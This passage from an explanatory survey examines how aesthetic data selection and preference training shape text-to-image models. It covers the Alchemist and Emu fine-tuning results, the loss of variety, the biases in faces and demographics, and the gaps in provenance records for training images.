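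2. For each layer $l$ and word $m$, it reduces the attention map $A_{l,m}$ to a single number, its overall strength $N_{l,m}(x)=\lVert A_{l,m}^{(x)}\rVert_2$ for image $x$.
3. The team sorted 1,000 images by hand into a better group $G$ and a worse group $B$. For each combination of layer and word, the program counts how often a better image has a stronger map than a worse one:

$$s_{l,m}=\sum_{g\in G}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{l,m}(g)>N_{l,m}(b)\right]$$

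4. It keeps the $K$ combinations with the highest counts, and an image's score is the sum of its $N_{l,m}$ over those combinations.

Suppose one combination gives three better images the strengths 5, 4 and 2 and two worse images the strengths 3 and 1. The better image has the higher strength in five of the six comparisons, while a useless combination would achieve this in about three. The program doesn't directly consider what a word means. It would keep "ugly" if that word's maps were stronger in the better group, and it would drop "blurry" if that word's maps were stronger in the worse group, even though "blurry" could have served as a warning.

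The score's aesthetic preferences thus come from the 1,000 images that the team sorted. Those images are also too few to check the final selection. Yandex kept the top 3,350 of 300 million images, about one in 90,000, and a random sample of 1,000 would almost never include one that good. The only way to judge whether the score still works at that extreme is to look at the models trained on the selected images.

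A private captioning model wrote new captions in the style of a fairly detailed user prompt, because such captions had worked better than exhaustive descriptions in earlier trials. The team also left out plain images and those with heavily blurred backgrounds, because it had found that simple pictures contributed almost nothing. Ding and colleagues also got poor results from simple pictures with their unrelated method of the same name.

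### What five models gained

Startsev and colleagues fine-tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on the 3,350 images. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on 3,350 random LAION-Aesthetics images that scored at least 6.5 and met the size rule. At the chosen settings, with batches of 80, each Alchemist image was used about 119 times for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (5,000 steps), 478 times for SD3.5 Large (20,000 steps) and 955 times for SD3.5 Medium (40,000 steps). Emu's 480 uses per image are well within that range.

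For each of 500 prompts, three trained annotators compared two pictures on four criteria, and the majority decided. The table gives the win rate of the Alchemist-tuned model, first against the untuned model and then against the LAION-tuned one.

| Model | Aesthetics | Complexity | Fit to prompt | Freedom from defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5 | 64% / 60% | 78% / 73% | 53% / 47% | 47% / 45% |
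| SD2.1 | 69% / 56% | 81% / 72% | 57% / 49% | 56% / 52% |
| SDXL | 61% / 58% | 78% / 78% | 52% / 49% | 51% / 57% |
| SD3.5 Medium | 57% / 58% | 67% / 73% | 51% / 48% | 50% / 49% |
| SD3.5 Large | 62% / 57% | 72% / 76% | 49% / 47% | 41% / 55% |

With 500 prompts and ties excluded, a win rate has to be above roughly 54% or below 46% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. By that measure, every model tuned on Alchemist improved in aesthetics, and improved more in complexity, meaning the amount of detail and content in a scene. The paper describes the advantage over LAION-tuned models as 12 to 20%, which matches the gap between win and loss rates on aesthetics alone (56% to 44%, for example, is 12 points). On complexity, the gap is 44 to 56 points. Alchemist most clearly makes pictures busier, and people also find them somewhat more beautiful.

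Fine-tuning hardly changed how well images matched their prompts, except for a small gain in SD2.1 over the untuned model. This is partly because the team looked for checkpoints with the best aesthetics and complexity that showed no significant decline in anything else. Startsev and colleagues mention recaptioning only for their own set, so the LAION images may have kept their web captions. If so, better captions could account for part of Alchemist's lead over the control.

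SD3.5 Large produced more visible defects after tuning, and a repeat with non-square pictures gave nearly the same win rate, 40%. Startsev and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that richer scenes have more places for defects to appear. The other is that newer models have probably been through a similar tuning stage already, and a second may disturb the results of the first. The control supports the second explanation, because the LAION-tuned version of SD3.5 Large made simpler pictures than the Alchemist-tuned one and still had more defects.

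Another experiment shows what the attention score contributed. The team selected a set of the same size using ordinary models for aesthetics, technical quality and complexity, and kept the rest of the process the same. The models tuned on Alchemist were only slightly ahead in aesthetics and complexity, and one of them, SD3.5 Medium, was slightly behind. But annotators preferred the Alchemist-tuned models for fit to the prompt 78 to 94% of the time, and these models also had fewer defects. The ordinary scorers were thus nearly good enough at finding attractive images, but tuning on the set they selected weakened the model's other abilities. Startsev and colleagues attribute this to strict cut-offs that skewed the content of the set and to pictures that were too complex.

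The fine-tuning took little compute. Tuning SD1.5 took 12 GPU-hours, compared with the 150,000 that CompVis reports for training Stable Diffusion 1. Yandex has since used the dataset to tune its own generator, YandexART 2.5, and its *BAGEL-7B-MoT Alchemist* is another open model tuned in the same way.

### Closer to Midjourney

FD-DINOv2, an automatic measure on which lower scores are better, works like FID but uses image features from a different network, DINOv2. After tuning on Alchemist, SDXL's score worsened from 73.4 to 97.4, although annotators preferred the tuned model's looks 61% of the time. The scores of the other four models improved.

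FD-DINOv2 here compares a model's pictures with MJHQ-30K, the set of Midjourney pictures that Ding and colleagues also used. *Playground v2.5* selected these by aesthetic score and CLIP score, with 3,000 in each of ten categories. A low FD-DINOv2 therefore means that a model's pictures resemble a polished selection of another model's output, but it doesn't directly measure how closely they resemble photographs.

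The measure also combines two kinds of difference:

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_g-\mu_r\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_g$ and $\mu_r$ are the average features of the generated and reference pictures, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_r$ describe how the features vary around them. The first term grows when the typical picture moves away from the reference. The second grows when the variation differs, for example because a tuned model's pictures have become more alike. SDXL's rise could come from either term, and we can't tell which from the total.

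Untuned SDXL had the lowest distance of all 15 models in the comparison, well below the newer SD3.5 Large at 91.4. SDXL's images probably already looked much like Midjourney's, and fine-tuning on Alchemist moved them towards a different style. If so, the rise in SDXL's distance is poor evidence that it got worse, and the four improvements are also weaker evidence that the other models got better.

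The paper also reports gains on automatic measures. Scores from the reward models ImageReward and HPSv2 went up for all five models. The CLIP score went up for only two, and every change was small.

### Two tests of size

Startsev and colleagues also built larger versions of Alchemist, with about 7,000 and 19,000 images, and found that the original was better. In its announcement, Yandex presents this as a sign that careful selection often matters more than volume. The result seems to contradict Emu, where 2,000 images worked better than 1,000.

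Dai and colleagues varied only the number of images, drawing random subsets from a finished selection so that the average quality stayed the same. Startsev and colleagues changed both number and quality, because they got more images by lowering the cut-off. About 82% of the images in their 19,000-image version had scored too low for the original set of 3,350. Their result shows that adding weaker images can do harm. They could have tested size alone by tuning on 1,000 images drawn at random from the original set, and quality alone by tuning on 3,350 drawn at random from the larger one.

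The results also vary more than the paper's phrase "consistently inferior performance" suggests. For SD3.5 Large, the original set was no better than the 7,000-image version, with win rates of 52% on aesthetics and 47% on complexity. Training on either of the larger sets made SD1.5 follow prompts better than the original did. For every model, the original clearly beat the 19,000-image version on aesthetics and complexity.

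Another comparison in the paper comes closer to testing size at constant quality, though the team ran it for a different reason. Only 31,000 of the LAION-Aesthetics images with scores above 6.5 were large enough to use. The control set of 3,350 was a random sample of these, and the team also tuned the five models on all 31,000. Alchemist's lead in aesthetics was as large over the full set as over the sample, or larger:

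| Alchemist's win rate on aesthetics | SD1.5 | SD2.1 | SDXL | SD3.5 Medium | SD3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against 3,350 LAION images | 60% | 56% | 58% | 58% | 57% |
| Against 31,000 LAION images | 59% | 62% | 66% | 65% | 62% |

Fine-tuning on nine times as many LAION images of the same quality brought no visible benefit. This evidence is indirect, because nobody compared the two LAION-tuned versions directly, and each figure could be off by about four points. Still, it suggests that Emu's result may be conditional. More images may help only if they are better than what the model already tends to produce, and images that merely pass an aesthetic cut-off may not be better.

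### Does fine-tuning teach or only narrow?

It is surprising that 100 pictures can change how a model draws thousands of subjects. Dai and colleagues' explanation is that the pre-trained model could already make beautiful pictures but made them only some of the time. Fine-tuning then restricts the output to the better part of what the model can do and adds little knowledge. One can write the idea as

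$$p(x\mid y)\propto q(x\mid y)\,g(x)$$

where $q(x\mid y)$ is the probability that the untuned model produces picture $x$ for prompt $y$, $p$ is the same probability after tuning, and $g(x)$ is large for pictures that resemble the selected ones. Suppose that 2% of a model's pictures of a lighthouse are excellent and that tuning makes these 49 times as likely relative to the rest. Half of its lighthouses will then be excellent. If the model has never learned what a sextant looks like, $q$ is close to zero for every correct picture of one, and no realistic $g$ will help.

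Several findings are consistent with this. Fine-tuning on a hundred images produced most of Emu's gain, although so few images cannot cover the subjects in 1,600 prompts. The selection criteria came from photography, but people also preferred Emu to SDXL for drawings, cartoons and other stylised prompts, by 81.7% to 16.3% on PartiPrompts. Two models with quite different designs improved in the same way. Fine-tuning on Alchemist changed the look of five models without making them much better at following prompts.

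If tuning mainly narrows the range of a model's output, it should also help least when the model's typical picture is already close to the target. *AGFSync* (2024) reports that tuning on MJHQ-30K raised the aesthetic score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 44.6 to 48.3, that of version 1.5 from 48.0 to 49.3, and that of SDXL only from 60.9 to 61.1. *InPO* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning improved SD1.5 but significantly degraded SDXL. Since SDXL improved with Alchemist, the choice of images evidently matters as well as the starting model.

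The defects in SD3.5 Large are harder to explain this way. Yandex's selected images had passed several filters for visible damage, so a model restricted to similar pictures should produce fewer defects, but it produced more. Tuning may shift broad features, such as colour and the number of objects, more easily than it enforces correct detail, so the model attempts crowded scenes that it draws less well. If so, tuning does narrow the model's output towards rich pictures, but only partly towards good ones.

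The reason Emu's images fit their prompts better is also unclear. The model may have learned something new from 2,000 careful captions, or it may have become more consistent at something it could already do.

A direct test would be to generate 200 pictures per prompt with the untuned model and have people compare the best one with an ordinary picture from the tuned model. In the lighthouse example, 98% of such batches would contain at least one excellent picture. If people still regularly preferred the tuned model's picture, tuning would have added something. It would also count against the hypothesis if a model tuned only on landscapes drew better landscapes but no better portraits, or if it began to correctly draw an object from the selected set that the untuned model always got wrong. Dai and colleagues expect that objects learned poorly in pre-training will still be drawn poorly after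 tuning, but they don't report measuring this.

Later developers have made narrowing a goal. *Z-Image* (2025), on one of the open models that generated pictures for MONET, describes fine-tuning as a move from maximum diversity to maximum quality. The team saw forgetting as a serious risk, particularly for rare subjects. As a precaution, its software estimated how rare each training example's subject was during fine-tuning, and showed the model rare subjects more often and common ones less often. Also to limit the harm from narrowing, the team fine-tuned several copies of the model, each leaning towards a different strength, and averaged their weights.

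### Training on preferences

For most recent models, developers follow fine-tuning on a small selected set with training on preferences, which further shapes the look of the images. They usually use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or both. DPO uses pairs of images for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. GRPO has the model generate several images for a prompt, scores them with a reward model and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Both methods also train the model on what to avoid, which a selected set can't do because it contains only good examples.

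Developers usually fine-tune a model first and then train it on preferences. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning on images that annotators chose for being "clear, rich in detail, bright, and photorealistic", followed by DPO on a larger scale and GRPO for smaller refinements. The Z-Image team used DPO for things a program can check, such as spelling and the number of objects, and GRPO for looks and realism. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning and four further stages. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on a set checked by people before reinforcement learning.

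Fine-tuning sets have become more varied. *NextStep-1* (2025) used 5 million examples, including pictures chosen by people, pictures from other generators and image-editing material. That is closer in size to a small pre-training collection than to Emu's 2,000 photographs.

Selected images can also be used in the preference stage. *Ovis-Image Technical Report* (2025) uses a pool of high-quality generated pictures for about 90% of its preference data. It pairs each picture chosen from the pool with one that the fine-tuned model made from the same prompt, and several scoring models are used to choose the better one. The look that the model learns from these pairs depends on another generator and on whatever ratings were used to train the scorers, so a list of the fine-tuning photographs would no longer account for it.

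Preference training has its own drawbacks. According to *ImageReFL* (2025), models tuned directly on a reward tend to produce similar-looking images and defects that the original model did not have. The paper addresses this by combining the reward with ordinary training on real images. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) reports that training on real images can replace labelled preference pairs. When this training followed GRPO-style training, it made the lighting and colours more natural and the pictures more varied in style.

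## How selection shows in the generated images

A filter that favours certain pictures makes a model generate more of them only if the selected set contains more of those pictures than the original pool, training on that set changes the model's output, and the change survives any later training. Taylor and colleagues audited which pictures the scorer rates highly and used captions and websites to examine what the selected set contains. A fair test of the output requires training the same model with and without the selection. Ding and colleagues compared training on an aesthetically chosen half and a random half of the same LAION images, but their three automatic scores provide little information about colour, variety or people.

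Most of the evidence on outputs comes from preference training, which uses a reward model's scores to adjust the generator directly. This may have stronger effects than filtering the training data, because a filter can only choose among existing pictures, while a generator trained on a reward can learn to produce pictures that score higher than any in its original data. Some experiments leave the model's weights unchanged and adjust only the random noise from which an image starts. They show what kinds of changes a reward favours, but not how much tuning has changed a model's images.

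### The "AI look"

*The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) describes the typical AI-generated image as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur. In summer 2025 the company Krea released FLUX.1 Krea, an open variant of the FLUX model meant to avoid this look. In passages the paper quotes, Krea explains that developers had concentrated on measurable skills, such as rendering text, and neglected style. Krea also blames the scoring models used to pick training images. It found that one of these, LAION's aesthetic predictor, was strongly biased towards images of women, blurred backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures.

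To address this, Krea tuned an early, raw version of FLUX to its own team's taste instead of an average of many people's. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* compares the result with OpenAI's image generator using descriptions of three photographs and finds Krea's pictures less glossy. The test is informal, and the two models differ in far more than who scored their images. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* also says the model overcomes the oversaturated look, but the company is promoting its own product.

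In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, Lee, Millon and colleagues describe pre-training Krea's next model with aesthetic scores used only to drop extremely poor images, and with AI-generated images excluded altogether. Early versions still had problems with high saturation and texture, which fine-tuning on a small, hand-picked set of highly aesthetic images helped to fix. A strict aesthetic cut-off therefore can't be the only cause of the glossy look, and selecting images for beauty can reduce that look if the people choosing them dislike it.

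*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the best source of measurements before and after tuning. Chen, Hu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1 dev towards the reward model HPSv2.1 with two common methods, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO. The variation in light and colour across its pictures fell from 0.408 to 0.259 with DanceGRPO and 0.168 with Flow-GRPO. The tuned models tended to return the same polished look even when prompts asked for dark or black-and-white photographs. Their HPSv2.1 scores rose, but scores from a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 6.07 and 5.89 respectively, so the polished look was specific to what HPSv2.1 scores highly.

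Fine texture is harder to connect to selection. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures generated by thirteen open models from 2022 to 2025, then tested them on real photographs. A classifier trained only on depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture, came fairly close to one trained on real images. One trained only on patches of 9 by 9 pixels did much worse, so the generated textures were less realistic than the shapes.

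Some of that loss comes from the autoencoder rather than aesthetics. When the team passed real photographs through Stable Diffusion 1.5's autoencoder before training, accuracy fell from 51.6% to 37.6% on fine detail, but only from 73.0% to 70.5% on whole pictures. The autoencoders of SDXL and FLUX caused almost the same loss.

### Variety

A common way to measure variety is to generate several images from one prompt, starting from different noise, and average the distance between them:

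$$D(y)=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the images for prompt $y$, and $d$ is the distance between two of them. *FouRA* (2024) uses LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) adds a distance between image embeddings.

Very different sets of pictures can have the same average distance. If three of four bicycle pictures are nearly identical, with distances of 0.1 between them, and the fourth is 0.7 from each of them, the average is 0.4, the same as for four pictures that all differ by 0.4. The average can also rise because backgrounds vary while the main subject stays the same. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, avoid this by having people judge one attribute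 at a time, such as the colour of an apple.

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested whether a model produces varied pictures when the prompts ask for them. They wrote 800 prompts for each of four kinds of variety.

| Model | Similarity of faces (lower is more varied) | Range of art styles | Spread of layouts | Variation in light and colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev, before this tuning | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
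| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
| SRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| D²-Align, HPSv2.1 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO reduced the range of styles by three quarters. Adding the CLIP score to the reward prevented much of this loss, and SRPO, another tuning method, widened the range of styles and layouts. The size of the loss therefore depends on the reward and the method. The team that developed D²-Align also created the benchmark on which it did best.

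Fine-tuning on selected images can also make a model's output less varied, even when nobody selected them for beauty. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) describes fine-tuning on images generated from random seeds that tend to arrange objects correctly. When the tuning adjusted all the weights, recall dropped by 43.6 points to 33.1, and the aesthetic score fell too. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images a model covers. *FouRA* reports that LoRA adapters at high strength often produced nearly identical images. Heavy training on a small, uniform set seems to be enough to reduce variety, whatever the images have in common.

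Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that newer models, given only a class name as the prompt, tended to produce tightly clustered images that covered less of the range of real photographs. Object detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) scored 11.9 in average precision, compared with 6.5 for FLUX.1 dev (2024), 3.1 for Qwen-Image (2025) and 20.2 for real images. Detailed captions restored much of the coverage. Recent models learn mostly from long captions, so a bare class name may be an unusual input for them, which could explain part of the trend without any aesthetic selection.

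### Requests for ugly or sad pictures

Narrowing matters most when users ask for something outside the usual range. Guo and colleagues also tested image generators with their rewritten captions, which specify things like blur or gloom, and compared each picture with one made from the ordinary caption. If a model follows the rewritten caption, the new picture should look less conventionally attractive and so get a lower HPSv3 score.

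| Model | Tuned towards | Drop in HPSv3 score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | Probably already tuned for looks | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 1.1 |
| FLUX.1 Krea | The Krea team's taste | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Base model | 5.2 |
| The same, tuned on GenEval | Following prompts | 4.9 |
| The same, tuned on PickScore | User preferences | 2.8 |

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1 dev, mostly failed to follow the requests. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten caption was no closer to the requested look than its ordinary picture. The evidence for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is weaker. Tuning on PickScore halved the drop in score, but the share of pictures that moved in the requested direction was not significantly lower than for the base model. Guo and colleagues treat Playground v2.5 as a tuned SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch, so comparing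 the two models can't isolate the effect of tuning.

The emotion test used 30 neutral prompts written for the study, with "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" inserted into each. BLIP, a model that matches images with text, then scored how clearly the face in each image showed the emotion.

| Model | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| DanceFlux | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
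| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

A preference for cheerful faces in DanceFlux's reward model, HPSv2, only partly explains why the generator gets negative emotions wrong. In a separate test with pairs of faces, HPSv2 gave the higher score to the requested negative emotion 70% of the time for anger, 64% for fear and 88% for sadness. Although HPSv2 was right about most pairs, training may have amplified a general preference that barely shows in individual comparisons.

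Optimising images for a reward model's score can produce the opposite of what the prompt requested. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) prompted PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and rated the results with an attractiveness classifier on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 after 20 steps of adjusting the starting noise to raise the score from the reward model HPSv2.1. For SDXL-Turbo, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward model had the prompt as input throughout, yet its score rose as the images stopped matching the prompt.

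### People

Audits of early Stable Diffusion documented gender and racial stereotypes, but an audit of a finished model can't show which stage of training produced them. Mannering and colleagues compared models before and after preference training, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. In both, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. The face generator also commonly turned non-white faces white. The attractiveness result is the least certain, because the classifier used to rate it agreed with human labels only 81% of the time, and tuning also removed visible defects, which may have raised the ratings.

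These findings don't directly apply to images chosen with LAION's predictor. When Mannering and colleagues edited individual features of faces, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the scores from four of five human-preference models. They found no clear pattern for LAION's predictor, even though it has a reputation for favouring pretty pictures.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied race and gender in three image generators by adjusting their starting noise (*Bias at the End of the Score*). They first searched for noise that would produce, say, an Asian woman from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", and then optimised that noise to raise a reward score. With HPS as the reward, 89% of the images that initially showed non-white people showed people classified as white after optimisation. The figure was 76% with ImageReward and 36% with plain CLIP. Images that initially showed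 white people almost always continued to do so.

When the researchers minimised the reward instead, the people mostly kept their original classification. This makes the reward a more likely cause of the earlier shift than fragile noise, where any change might return the model to its usual output. However, the classifier was itself based on CLIP, from which HPS was developed.

Optimising for PickScore also raised the share of images flagged as unsafe for work, by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Optimising for LAION's aesthetic score produced a similar gender gap with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo. This is one of the few tests of generated images that involve LAION's predictor, but it changed the noise given to the generator rather than the training data.

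The direction of gender bias varies, so any claim that preference training favours women should be specific to a reward model and a set of prompts. In Mannering and colleagues' noise experiment with HPSv2.1, 61 faces changed from male to female and three changed from female to male. Abdel Magid and colleagues used prompts about jobs instead of plain portraits and found that ImageReward turned more than 39% of the women into men. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), on video generators, reports that HPSv2.0 differed greatly from CLIP in its gender preference, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore did not differ significantly on average.

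Comparisons of publicly available models also give mixed results. *INFELM* (2025) found that base Stable Diffusion models tended to show less gender and skin-tone bias than the fine-tuned Realistic Vision versions. Another fine-tuned model, Openjourney v4, had the best skin-tone result but relatively high gender bias. Differences in the models' fine-tuning data may explain these results, but the comparison didn't control for them.

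### But people prefer the tuned pictures

Developers can reply that tuning gives people what they want. Emu's high win rates support this, and its success with drawings and cartoons is good evidence that tuning on selected photographs does not make a model worse at other kinds of images.

Win rates don't measure variety, because annotators compared pictures one pair at a time. A model that draws the same handsome face in every portrait can win every comparison. This may not matter to someone who needs a single attractive image, but it hurts users who want several different ideas or an unusual picture, and people whose faces appear less often.

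Ratings of face images also reflect both the quality of the picture and the attractiveness of the person. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank face images in sets of four. Participants believed all the images were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Between two real photographs, they tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge only image quality. The bias was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

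The researchers then simulated a leaderboard with selected faces. Generated faces that were 34 points more attractive on a 100-point scale led the real photographs by 124 Elo points, or about two wins in every three comparisons. The selection was deliberately extreme, so the result shows that attractiveness can distort a ranking but doesn't measure how much it distorts existing ones.

Human preference doesn't explain every bias. *BAFIS* (2026), which tested pictures of people in different occupations, found that FLUX.1 dev was biased towards female faces for English prompts, but this bias did not improve its ratings from human judges.

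### Attempts to correct the effects

D²-Align changes the reward before training the generator on it. Chen, Hu and colleagues had noticed that adding "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for a glossy picture, so they looked for a more general correction:

1. With the generator fixed, the program learns a vector $b$ in the reward model's text-embedding space.
2. It adds $b$ to the prompt's embedding and subtracts it, rescales both results to length 1, and calls them $e_+$ and $e_-$.
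3. It replaces the prompt's embedding with $\tilde e=e_-+\omega(e_+-e_-)$, where $\omega=1.5$.
4. It fixes $b$ and trains the generator on the corrected reward.

The program sets $b$ so that the untuned generator's images score well, which probably reduces what the model gains by making its images glossier. The tuned model's images were more varied than those of FLUX.1 dev on all four measures. Its GenEval score was 0.636, close to the original 0.663 and well above DanceGRPO's 0.522.

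Mannering and colleagues correct the score itself. For a face with predicted attractiveness $A$ and score $S$, they use $\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$, choosing $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ so that $\hat S$ depends as little as possible on $A$ while staying close to $S$. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The method inherits any bias in the attractiveness classifier, and a developer would still have to train a generator on the corrected scores to learn whether the faces it produces change.

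Krea 2 uses a language model to expand short prompts into detailed ones. The model tended to settle on one safe style because that earned high image rewards, so Lee and colleagues added a reward for visual differences among images made from the same user prompt. Variety quickly collapsed again when they reduced this reward's weight too far, so they kept the reward throughout training. It helps more with short prompts such as "a cat" than with prompts that already specify every detail.

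Other methods work on finished models. In *It's Never Too Late*, Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026) optimise the starting noise so that pictures from the same prompt differ more, while preserving image quality. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) describes guiding FLUX's internal features during generation, which increased variety and only marginally changed how well pictures matched their prompts. Both results suggest that the models retain much variety that they rarely show, which fits the idea that fine-tuning mainly narrows a model's output. Neither method can supply subjects that a filter kept out of the training data.

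### Separating the filter from the web data

A model may generate mostly young women because such pictures are common on the web, because a filter kept more of them, or because later tuning favoured them. To isolate the filter's effect, a developer could train the same generator on two equally large sets from one web pool, one chosen at random and one by aesthetic score. The captions, computing and image sizes should match, and neither model should go through preference training.

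Suppose that women make up 30% of the doctors in pictures from the model fine-tuned on randomly chosen images, and 45% in pictures from the model fine-tuned on aesthetically selected ones. The filter then accounts for the 15-point difference, while the 30% reflects the web data, the captions and the text encoder. To help explain the difference, a third model could be fine-tuned on images chosen at random but with the same mix of subjects as the aesthetic set. If 40% of its doctors were women, about 10 of the 15 points would come from which subjects the filter kept, and the rest from which pictures of those subjects it selected.

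About 1,600 pictures per model would be enough to detect a five-point difference four times out of five. The developer would also need to repeat the training, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance. Ding and colleagues' two halves of LAION are suitable training sets for a small version of this test. That version would need new measurements of style, variety and people, and ideally a larger model and longer training.

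Testing the effect of a small fine-tuning set would be cheaper. Krea has released the base version of Krea 2, which it calls "diverse and highly malleable", and a finished version called Turbo. Comparing them would measure the combined effect of all the later training. To test selection alone, someone could fine-tune one copy of the base version on a few thousand beautiful images and another on the same number of ordinary images of the same subjects, using one model to caption both sets.

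## What is recorded about training images, and where the record is lost

*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes a photograph with a one-line credit. The credit lists the title ("Toronto: Riverdale farm"), the maker (City of Toronto), the source (Flickr) and the licence (CC BY 2.0), and notes that the picture is cropped. These details cover all four questions about provenance: source, maker, terms of use and processing history. Training images almost never have such a credit, although many come from web pages that could have supplied part of it.

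### From the web page to the dataset

Each address in a list like LAION-5B only records where a file was on the day the collector found it. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, the pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs on which DataComp's filters were tested. They point out that the owner of an address can take the image down or put a different one there. Someone who downloads the collection a year later may train on pictures that no filter checked. Publishing a hash of each file, a short code that changes if any byte does, would let them detect such changes.

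The address also points to the image file rather than the page that displayed it, where the photographer's name and the site's terms usually appear. The collecting software found the image by reading that page's code, so it could have kept the page's address too, but LAION-5B and CommonPool don't include it.

Lee and colleagues tried to work out terms of use from file addresses alone, using the 50 most common domains in an English-language sample. Content delivery networks, which store copies of files for other websites, supplied 27.1% of the images from these domains, and website hosts another 18.6%. If a shop keeps its pictures on Amazon's storage service, Amazon's terms don't show what the shop allows. Largely for this reason, the researchers couldn't assign a licence type to 46.9% of the images. About 60% of the images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping.

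LAION's links lead to bare image files, so any credits on the surrounding web page are lost before a developer downloads the image. Legal discussions sometimes place this loss later. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), an article on copyright, treats the links as leading to images in context on their pages, often with credits for the author and owner, and argues that developers can hardly fail to know that training discards this information.

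Some owners put a copyright notice in the image file itself, in the EXIF data that cameras and editing programs store there. Among 47.7 million images with English captions, Lee and colleagues found a copyright entry in the EXIF data of 2.28%. Only 0.21% had a notice in the caption, and 0.08% had one in text visible in the picture. The researchers estimate that about 122 million images in all of CommonPool have some kind of notice. Nearly nine in ten of the images with a notice had it in the EXIF data, which a model never processes because it trains on pixels or on latents computed from them. Copyright doesn't depend on a notice, so these figures are a poor measure of how many of the images are protected.

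A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. Lee and colleagues found one on 106 of 955 randomly chosen images, or 11%. Developers remove watermarked images so that models don't learn to draw watermarks, but this raises the share of images that don't show who made them. Deduplication can raise it further, because MONET's copy detector matches a watermarked picture with a clean copy and may keep the clean one. Watermark detectors are also unreliable. On 1,308 LAION images, LAION's published watermark scores flagged about half of the watermarked pictures at the usual cut-off, and only a third of the flagged pictures had a watermark.

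Terms change too, so a record of them needs a date. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the automated programs that may visit it. Yet about 353,000 images in Lee and colleagues' sample were on sites whose file now mentions Common Crawl's program, and 89% of these images were on sites that now block it completely. The researchers suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. CommonPool still links to the images on these sites, and people download them with software that uses a different name from Common Crawl's program.

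Images from other sources can be harder to trace than those scraped from the web. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (2025) points out that scraped data often comes with web addresses and dates, while digitised material and recorded broadcasts may have nothing that connects them to their owners. The private collections of posters and slides that some developers now add to their training data could have the same problem.

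A large collection can keep much better records. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes gathering 38 million images from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist. The team wrote a separate program for each museum and library source to extract the origin and licence of every image. For Wikimedia, it waited two weeks between reading an image's metadata and downloading the file, which presumably gave volunteers time to catch false licence claims. This worked because these institutions keep catalogues. Most of the web has none, but keeping the address of the page where an image appeared would at least let someone look there for its origin and licence.

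### Copies and captions

Deduplication removes web addresses along with images. MONET dropped about 26.9 million copies. Some had the same address as the copy that stayed, but others had their own address and sometimes their own caption. If MONET keeps a poster shop's larger file instead of the photographer's, and only the photographer's website named the photographer, the name is lost, and a search of the dataset for that website finds nothing.

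Keeping the discarded addresses would take less than 3 gigabytes of storage, even if every dropped copy had its own address of 100 characters. Aubin and colleagues suggest that users can find near copies through MONET's published search index, but the index covers only the images that stayed in the dataset.

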